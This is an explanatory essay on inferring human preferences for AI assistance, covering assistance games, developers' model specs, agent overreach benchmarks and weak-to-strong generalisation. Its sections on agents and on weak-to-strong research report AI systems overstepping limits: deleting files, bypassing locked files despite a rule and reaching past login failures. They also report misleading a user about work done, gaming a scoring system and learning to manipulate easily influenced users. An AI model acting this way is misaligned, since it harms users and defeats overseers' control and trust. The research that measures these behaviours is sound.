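*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance designers have to strike in setting how uncertain an AI is, since an AI that is too sure stops deferring to people it thinks are irrational, and one that is too unsure asks too often to be much use.

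### Learning to help without knowing the goal

Assistance games are also hard to compute, because the AI has to plan for everything the person might want. Most earlier experiments allowed about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house they are to build.

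A standard learning method failed because the AI's early guesses about where to put blocks were mostly wrong, and it learned to place almost none. Rewarding the AI only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the AI might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and the AI uses these predictions to search for good actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess. In simulations, the AI built about 26% of each house, and the simulated person needed 179 moves instead of 245. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If a player broke one wrongly placed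 block, the AI often removed others like it.

The AI needed a good model of the player. Models that assumed nearly perfect play built much faster than real people and predicted their moves badly. The best helpers were trained with a model that imitated recordings of five people and also planned ahead. This agrees with the evidence from chess that a model has to learn people's limits from human play.

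This shows that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals. It doesn't test a capability gap, because the players knew exactly which house they wanted and could recognise and remove a wrong block. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version in which both sides learn over many rounds, and compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned. The paper's guarantees don't help if the model doesn't include what the person wants.

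### What developers tell their models

AI companies also give their models written guidance on how far to go beyond a request. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving just one could be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

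The constitution also asks Claude to consider the goal behind a request and the standards a user wouldn't think to mention. If a programmer asks it to fix one bug, it should point out any others it notices but not necessarily fix them. It also shouldn't switch to another programming language, even if the programmer didn't rule that out. In the terms used earlier, these instructions guard against both overlooking and overshooting.

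OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise asks models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, but forbids them to pursue goals that the instruction doesn't state or logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must check back. The model must keep to that agreement even if going beyond it seems best for the user.

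A rule with no exception for the user's interest doesn't depend on how confident the AI is, so it avoids the calculation that led the 95%-certain AI to act. Claude's constitution has a similar rule against undermining human oversight, which applies even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. These rules are a practical answer to Carey's objection if training makes a model follow them.

OpenAI replaced its guidance in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new passage covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. Mowshowitz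 (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

### Agents that go too far

Overshooting is easy to measure in AI agents that can run commands and change files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates *action overreach*, such as phoning an airport without being asked, from *data overreach*, such as reading someone's bank records to help with a travel budget.

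*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks that each gave the agent a chance to do more than the user wanted. In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder.

How often a model went too far depended heavily on the software around it. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, models went too far in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In the other three products, they did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the others, although Qu and colleagues excluded its runs that timed out. They tested the products with permission checks turned off, so users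 who keep the checks on should see less overreach.

In a smaller set of 76 tasks, they compared prompts that spelled out what the user had agreed to with otherwise identical prompts that didn't. Removing this text raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0–4% to 16–21%, depending on the model. The agents respected boundaries much more often when told about them than when they had to infer them. In one broader test, however, removing the text raised overreach by only 2.6 percentage points.

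In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (November 2026) tested three newer models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by continuing 100 real coding sessions in three ways.

| Situation | Sessions out of 100 in which the model went too far |
|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | 6 to 31 |
| The model's login fails, and a colleague's login details may be within reach | 1 to 6 |
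| The file the model needs to change is locked | 87 to 94 |

One user asked how feasible a change was, and DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." Kimi K3 made unrequested changes like this about twice as often as DeepSeek. The count includes edits to comments and notes, which some users might not mind. On the researchers' overall scale from 1 to 10, the models averaged about 1.5, so severe overreach was rare.

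A lock on a file could be deliberate or a mistake, but the models mostly removed it and carried on without asking. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing locked files, two models stopped removing locks altogether, but Kimi K3 still got round the lock in 13 sessions. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. In that session, it was putting the task ahead of the user's wishes rather than misreading them.

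*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) gave eight models 30 security tasks that they could complete only by breaking the stated limits. The models stayed within the limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of cases. More capable models didn't necessarily break the limits more often. Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits, and it stayed within the limits 35.6 percentage points more often when they applied.

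### Asking, undoing and keeping options open

In the original off-switch example, deferring to the fallible judge is worth 3.2 more than doing nothing, so an AI in doubt should ask as long as the question burdens the person by less than that. But an agent may take hundreds of small steps in an hour, and OpenAI's 2025 guidance warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. Someone who confirms everything lets every bad action through, so asking them is worth −2, the same as acting without permission, minus the time they spend clicking. Claude's constitution counts unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault.

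Asking also fails if the person can't understand the choice. The AI can explain it in simpler terms, but it then decides what to leave out, and it may omit what the person would have cared about.

If the AI can undo its action, the person only has to recognise a bad result, not foresee it. Suppose a bad action that is undone leaves a total loss of 1. Trying the action is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, almost as much as deferring to a perfect judge. If the person fails to notice one bad result in five, the value falls to about 4.1. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to delete old promotional emails, and the model should offer to archive them instead so that the user can get them back.

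This rule doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or revealing a secret, and some of those are worth taking. It also fails if the harm takes years to appear, or if the action changes the person who has to decide whether to undo it.

Finally, an AI that doesn't know what people want could protect their ability to get it later. In 2020, Alexander Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an AI for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. This discourages it from breaking things or gathering power as a side effect. Yuqing Du and colleagues tried a more direct approach the same year, training AIs to increase a person's influence over what happens next without inferring what the person is trying to do.

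An AI that protects people's options needs to know less about their goals, which is useful when those goals are hard to infer. But people often want fewer options. A guest may hope someone will take the chips away, and a couple who marry deliberately give up some options. The AI also needs some way to decide which options matter, since a thousand extra shades of wallpaper don't make up for losing the right to vote.

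### Overruling people for their own good

The result Milli and colleagues proved can be read as an argument for *paternalism*, overriding people's choices for their own benefit. As the capability gap widens, an AI will more often seem to know better than the person it serves.

The off-switch calculation leaves out how much people value making their own decisions. Suppose being allowed to decide is worth 2 to someone. When the AI is 95% sure, the value of deferring then rises from 7.4 to 9.4, which is more than the 8.5 from acting. An AI that understood this about people would defer to them more often.

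But this doesn't protect people's choices when the stakes are high. If the action is instead worth +1,000 or −2,000, acting beats deferring by 110 points, and adding 2 points to deferring for the value of deciding doesn't change the result. An AI that treats autonomy as one benefit among many will tend to override people on major decisions, such as medical treatment, and defer to them on minor ones, such as what to wear.

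The companies' guidance treats autonomy more like a right. Claude's constitution says that users are entitled to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. It should also care about the user's long-term wellbeing without lecturing them. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) quotes Amanda Askell, the constitution's lead author, as saying that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

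Respecting the user's decision works well when the AI can explain its concern and the user can weigh it. When the capability gap is wide, the AI may be right but unable to explain why, like the humans who couldn't tell the ants about infection. Respecting the decision then leaves the user worse off, and they may never find out how. It may still be the better choice as long as people can't check whether the AI is right about what is good for them.

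### Changing what people want

In a standard assistance game, the person's preferences, represented by θ, stay the same throughout. If the AI's actions change what the person wants, the AI will misread them, because it treats each new choice as evidence about their original wishes. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a reward function inferred from past behaviour may stop applying once the AI has changed the person's surroundings. It adds that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but not about whether they have one.

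Designers could let θ change, but they would then have to decide whether a person's earlier or later wishes count. Suppose a reader enjoys difficult novels and an AI chooses their books for a year. If it chooses thrillers, the reader will gradually come to prefer them.

| | A year of novels | A year of thrillers |
|---|---|---|
| Value by the reader's wishes at the start | 5 | 1 |
| Value by the reader's wishes at the end of that year | 5 | 8 |

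An AI that tries to make the reader as satisfied as possible at the end of the year chooses thrillers. One that follows the reader's original wishes chooses novels, but following that rule, it would also never introduce anyone to music they would have to learn to like. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when people's wishes change. Each either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious.

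The AI doesn't need to intend any of this. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users who were easily influenced. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. Training on user feedback can therefore teach a model to change people as well as flatter them.

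Claude's constitution offers a partial test for whether users' reliance on Claude is acceptable, which is whether they would endorse it on reflection. A similar test could apply to changes in what people want. Someone who takes a language course expects to enjoy foreign films more afterwards, and approves of that change both before and after. The novel reader might object at the start and be delighted at the end, but an AI good enough at changing people could produce that delight every time.

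Giving the reader a veto at the start would prevent this, but it would also prevent some changes they would have been grateful for. The AI would have to predict how its choices would change the reader and tell them before it began.

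## Testing preference inference across a gap

An AI's account of what people want needs testing before they rely on it. The four main kinds of test, from weakest to strongest, check whether the AI can predict choices it hasn't seen, whether it can recover preferences that an experimenter planted in a simulated person, whether a real person agrees with the AI's account after thinking it over, and whether that person is satisfied after living with the result.

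### From predicted choices to lived results

In the first test, the tester hides some of a person's choices, lets the AI learn from the rest and counts how many of the hidden ones it predicts. Huang and colleagues, for example, asked models to fill in missing survey answers. The test is easy to run, and it exposes an AI that knows little about the person. But all three accounts of the diner who always orders cake would get a perfect score, including the one in which the diner hates cake. A low score can also mislead, because if someone picks the better of two options only 73% of the time, an AI that knows their preferences perfectly will still get about a quarter of its predictions wrong.

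The test is more informative if the hidden choices come from a different setting. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had language models play characters with 24 different sets of priorities in three games about sharing money or a common resource. They estimated each character's preferences together with its errors, such as planning only one step ahead. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Estimates from standard tests of the same preferences, which mostly examine one preference at a time, didn't reliably predict what the characters did when their aims conflicted. The players were AI characters, so people may differ, but the result is a reason not to trust an inference that has only predicted questionnaire answers.

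Abels and colleagues could also run the second test, because they had written the characters' priorities themselves. The inferred preferences broadly matched the written ones, with some differences between models and games. Writing the preferences in advance solves the problem in the cake example, because the tester already knows whether the diner hates the cake.

*Hear2Act* (2026) shows how to make such a test hard to pass by luck. A simulated user asks for a cheap flight but doesn't mention three other preferences: it must be nonstop, they would like a short journey, and they would slightly prefer to travel by day. The assistant chooses from a list of 11 flights. Eight cover every combination of meeting or failing these preferences, one meets all three but is worse in some other way, and two break the original request. An assistant that picked at random would find the best flight 9% of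 the time.

An assistant could also pass by stereotyping. It might guess that a lawyer likes formal answers and be right without having learned anything about this lawyer. *APM* (2026) prevents this by giving simulated users arbitrary tastes, so an assistant can beat the baseline only by learning from a user's past conversations.

A simulated person wants exactly what the tester wrote down, so they have no half-formed wishes and none that the tester couldn't put into words. If the tester also wrote the rule that determines the person's mistakes and gave the AI the same rule, success shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

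In the third test, a real person reviews the AI's conclusion and can reject it. This would catch the mistake in the example of the diner who hates cake. It is worse at catching persuasive mistakes. In the resuscitation study, for example, people agreed with recommendations that contradicted their own choices. To check for this, a tester can record people's own answers first, or show some of them the opposite conclusion with equally good arguments. If they accept that conclusion just as readily, their agreement is weak evidence that the AI is right.

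Reflection can also create the preference that the AI is supposed to have found. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. All of them needed examples or an explanation of at least one feature before they could state a preference. They went on to state one 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. An AI that had guessed these preferences beforehand would have been guessing at something that didn't exist yet, and the examples it chose might have led people to prefer what it had guessed.

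The fourth test is to wait and see how things turn out. It is the strongest because it includes consequences that neither the AI nor the person thought of. The chatbot whose advice shoppers liked until they learned what they had bought would have failed it. This test is slow, though, so testers tend to use substitutes. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), for example, has a model estimate how satisfied each user would be with each reply.

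Even people's real verdict after ten years is limited, because they have seen only the life they got and may have adapted to it, like the reader who came to love thrillers. They may never know if an AI overlooked something they would have loved.

### Discovering what users haven't said

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic recent benchmark, uses data from 42 real people. They logged their meals, work, shopping, moods and so on for four to six weeks, then answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers gave the logs to 54 models and asked them to predict the answers.

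Each question had four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, presumably because some answers are more common than others. The full log raised the average to 47.2%, and a description of the person added another 3.5 points. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, 73.2%, when models were also given a summary of the person's survey answers. The summary was deliberately vague and didn't mention any question, but it was based on the same answers the models had to predict. About half of the log entries were also synthetic, and the researchers wrote many of them to reflect the person's survey answers through behaviour. When they removed these entries for four models, accuracy from the log fell by 2 to 11 points. An assistant with only someone's real diary would therefore probably score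 below 55%.

The table shows how scores varied with capability when models had all the information, including the summary.

| Comparison | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest, GPT-6 | Luna, Sol, Astra | 64.5%, 67.0%, 73.2% |
| Smallest to largest, Claude 5.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 50.0%, 65.1%, 69.5% |
| Older to newer, GPT | GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | 58.5%, 62.6% |
| Older to newer, Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.8, 5.5 | 64.5%, 59.9%, 69.5% |
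| Older to newer, Claude Haiku | 4.5, 5.5 | 62.5%, 50.0% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same release. Newer models usually did better than older ones, but Claude Haiku's score fell 12.5 points between versions. So general capability helps with this task but doesn't guarantee improvement.

An assistant in conversation also has to decide what to ask, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Saracay and colleagues' CoShop benchmark has 300 simulated shoppers, each based on a real person's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. Each shopper has one item in mind but at first knows only a few of the features that matter to them. They can answer direct questions about some features but need to see examples or hear an explanation before they can answer about others. After at most five turns, the assistant recommends five items and the shopper picks one.

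Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had their full preferences from the start, but only 27.6% when it had to discover them. None of the five models uncovered more than 54% of shoppers' preferences in any category. GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model, reached that figure, and it uncovered more than GPT-5.2 did for clothes, films and books. GPT-5.2 still led more shoppers to the right clothes (56% against 42%) because it searched the catalogue more thoroughly, but it led far fewer to the right film (21% against 46%).

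The larger models seem to have tried to save the shopper's time. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said. No model explained technical features unprompted, so shoppers never formed preferences about those features. These models are well behind those of late 2026, for which nobody seems to have published CoShop results. But this failure has more to do with how a model converses than with how well it reasons, so better reasoning alone might not fix it.

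The choice of model also mattered little in *Agentic-Priors* (2026), which had language models guess a new user's preferences before seeing any of the user's choices. On a set of travel choices, all but one of the alternatives tested came within two percentage points of the main model's accuracy. They differed more on a measure that also penalises a model for misjudging how strong the preferences are. All of them were fairly small, so this is weak evidence about the largest models.

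Assistants also struggle when people's preferences change. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes a benchmark of 360 simulated users whose preferences shift over time. All 25 models tended to choose the user's earlier preference.

An assistant can score well for completing a task without discovering anything. In *π-Bench* (2026), the simulated user eventually tells the assistant whatever it failed to work out or ask about, so an assistant that waits can still complete the task. The benchmark therefore separately scores how much the assistant found out by its own efforts.

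### Simulated users who make it easy

CoShop, *Hear2Act* and *π-Bench* all use language models to play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how much difference this makes. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The same customer service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

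Simulated customers leave the agent less to infer than real ones do. A person tends to start with something like "I need help with a return", while a simulated customer may supply a full name, email address, order number and date in one message. In the study, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained when things went wrong, while the simulated customers politely tried something else. An agent that never faces vague or annoyed users can therefore score well on inferring preferences that the users mostly stated outright.

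As a simulated customer, GPT-5.1 also gave the agent much higher marks than people did for seeming human and for being worth using again. Scoring by a fixed rule isn't a safe alternative. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check counted as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it counted as successes. But people can be wrong about whether a refund went through. They were also acting out assigned goals, so even this study didn't test whether the agent could find out what they themselves wanted.

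Simulated users can make an assistant look better or worse than it would with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people in four countries and found that the simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Results also depend on which model plays the user. In the *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded 45.5% of the time when GPT-5-mini played the user, but 26.0% when another copy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. That difference of 19.5 percentage points is larger than the difference between many pairs of assistants.

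More capable models don't reliably simulate users more realistically, either. Zhou and colleagues found that greater capability improved realism among OpenAI's models but not in general. They suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with real people to see whether the same assistants perform best.

### A weak model teaching a strong one

None of these tests has a large capability gap, because people understand flights and sweaters well. Researchers can create a gap by using a small AI model in place of the human. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, they train a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one, then check whether the strong model outperforms the weaker one.

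Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could have achieved. The share of the gap recovered is

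share = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model gets 60% right, the student 66% and the ceiling model 80%, the student closes 6 of the 20 points between the weak model and the ceiling, a share of 0.3. The share would be 0 if the student copied the weak model exactly and 1 if it ignored all of the weak model's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat its teacher because a large model can already distinguish, say, positive reviews from negative ones, and the labels only have to indicate that this is the task. The student may then learn to apply that distinction more easily than it learns the teacher's particular errors. On ordinary language tasks, such students often recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% after a change to training that reinforced their own confident answers.

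The students did much worse at learning preferences. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the gap was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student learned to copy its teacher's mistakes.

Results since then have been mixed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the teacher and student were closer in size. For instance, a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a 7-billion teacher than with a 1.5-billion one. But a larger teacher may also give better labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. Improvements were also larger with a 3-billion teacher and a 7-billion student than with a 1.5-billion teacher and a 3-billion student, although those gaps are similar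 in proportion.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents recovered 0.97 of it within five days. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems.

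That is a large improvement on 10%, but the models were tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters in the teacher and 4 billion in the student. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by retraining a model with many random starting points and keeping whichever scored best. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks. Anyone who tests a capable AI's grasp of preferences should expect similar tricks if the AI benefits from a high score.

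Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested students on preferences from datasets they hadn't trained on, with different questions and different raters. With the basic method, students fell 1.0 point short of the ceiling on their own dataset but 6.4 points short on the others. About 5.2 of the 6.4 points remained even when the student learned from correct labels, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset, and a better teacher wouldn't have removed it. For someone deciding whether to trust an AI, this is at least as worrying as a weak teacher, because a very capable AI will often have to apply what it has learned to options unlike any that people have rated.

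The share can also mislead when the gap is small. In one of their cases, correct labels would have improved on the weak model by only about 0.26 points, so a student that gained 0.45 points recovered 173% of the gap, and one that lost 3.42 points recovered −1,315%. It's safer to look at the three accuracies as well.

Burns and colleagues note two ways their experiments may be easier than the real problem. A future AI will probably know human errors very well, which would make them easier to copy than a small model's errors. Today's strong models also learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, so their knowledge of the tasks may be easier to bring out than knowledge no human ever had. Preferences add a further difficulty, because the "correct" labels are people's ratings, which include mistakes.

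### When nobody can check the answer

If an AI concludes that people would want a change no person can understand, that conclusion can only be checked indirectly. Testers can't hide past choices to see whether the AI can predict them, because nobody has ever faced the option. They can't plant a preference about something they can't describe. Asking people to reflect doesn't help if they can't follow the explanation, and if people try living with the change, it may be impossible to undo.

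One method is to measure how accuracy changes with the size of the capability gap, then extend the trend to gaps that nobody can test. Suppose a student model recovers 0.6 of the performance gap when it has ten times its teacher's computing power, 0.5 at a hundred times and 0.4 at a thousand times. A straight line through these points reaches zero at ten million times. A curve that falls by about 18% with each tenfold increase fits almost as well, giving 0.60, 0.49 and 0.40, but it predicts 0.18 at ten million times. Three measurements aren't enough to determine which is right, and the choice matters most for the gaps that nobody can test.

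Observed trends differ by task. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the share of the gap recovered rose with the size of the student on language tasks, fell on chess puzzles and stayed low for preferences. Someone who studied only the language tasks would have expected larger gaps to be harmless. A steady share can also hide a growing shortfall. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, recovering 0.3 of the gap leaves the student 14 points below the ceiling. If the ceiling rises to 95%, the same share leaves it 24.5 points below.

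Extending a trend also assumes that whatever caused it still applies. The ants' difficulty with an antifungal differed in kind from their difficulty with a bridge, because they had no concept of infection at all. Another assumption is that we know how large the real gap is. Researchers can measure the computing power of two models, but nobody knows how many factors of ten separate a person from a particular AI. Finally, extending the trend assumes that the AI behaves the same way whether or not people can check it.

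Another approach is to cross the gap in small steps, with people checking a slightly more capable AI, which then helps to check the next one. Burns and colleagues tried this with a chain of models and found that it helped considerably with chess, slightly with language tasks and not at all with predicting human preferences. Small losses could also add up over a long chain. If each step preserved 95% of what people wanted, ten steps would preserve about 60%.

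Testers can also use gaps between people. In *sandwiching*, which Burns and colleagues compare with their own method, people who don't know a subject work with an AI that may know more than they do, and experts then judge the result. A tester could have an AI infer which treatment a patient would choose if they understood the medicine, then compare that with what the patient says after months of study. Because study can close this gap, the test can't show how well an AI would infer preferences across a gap that no amount of study could close.

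In a similar test, researchers could train an AI only on writing from before 1990, describe smartphones to it and ask what people would want from them. People today know a good deal about what they like and dislike in smartphones, so they could mark the answer. But smartphones also changed what people want, so the researchers would have to decide whether to mark it by the standards of users today or of people in 1989.
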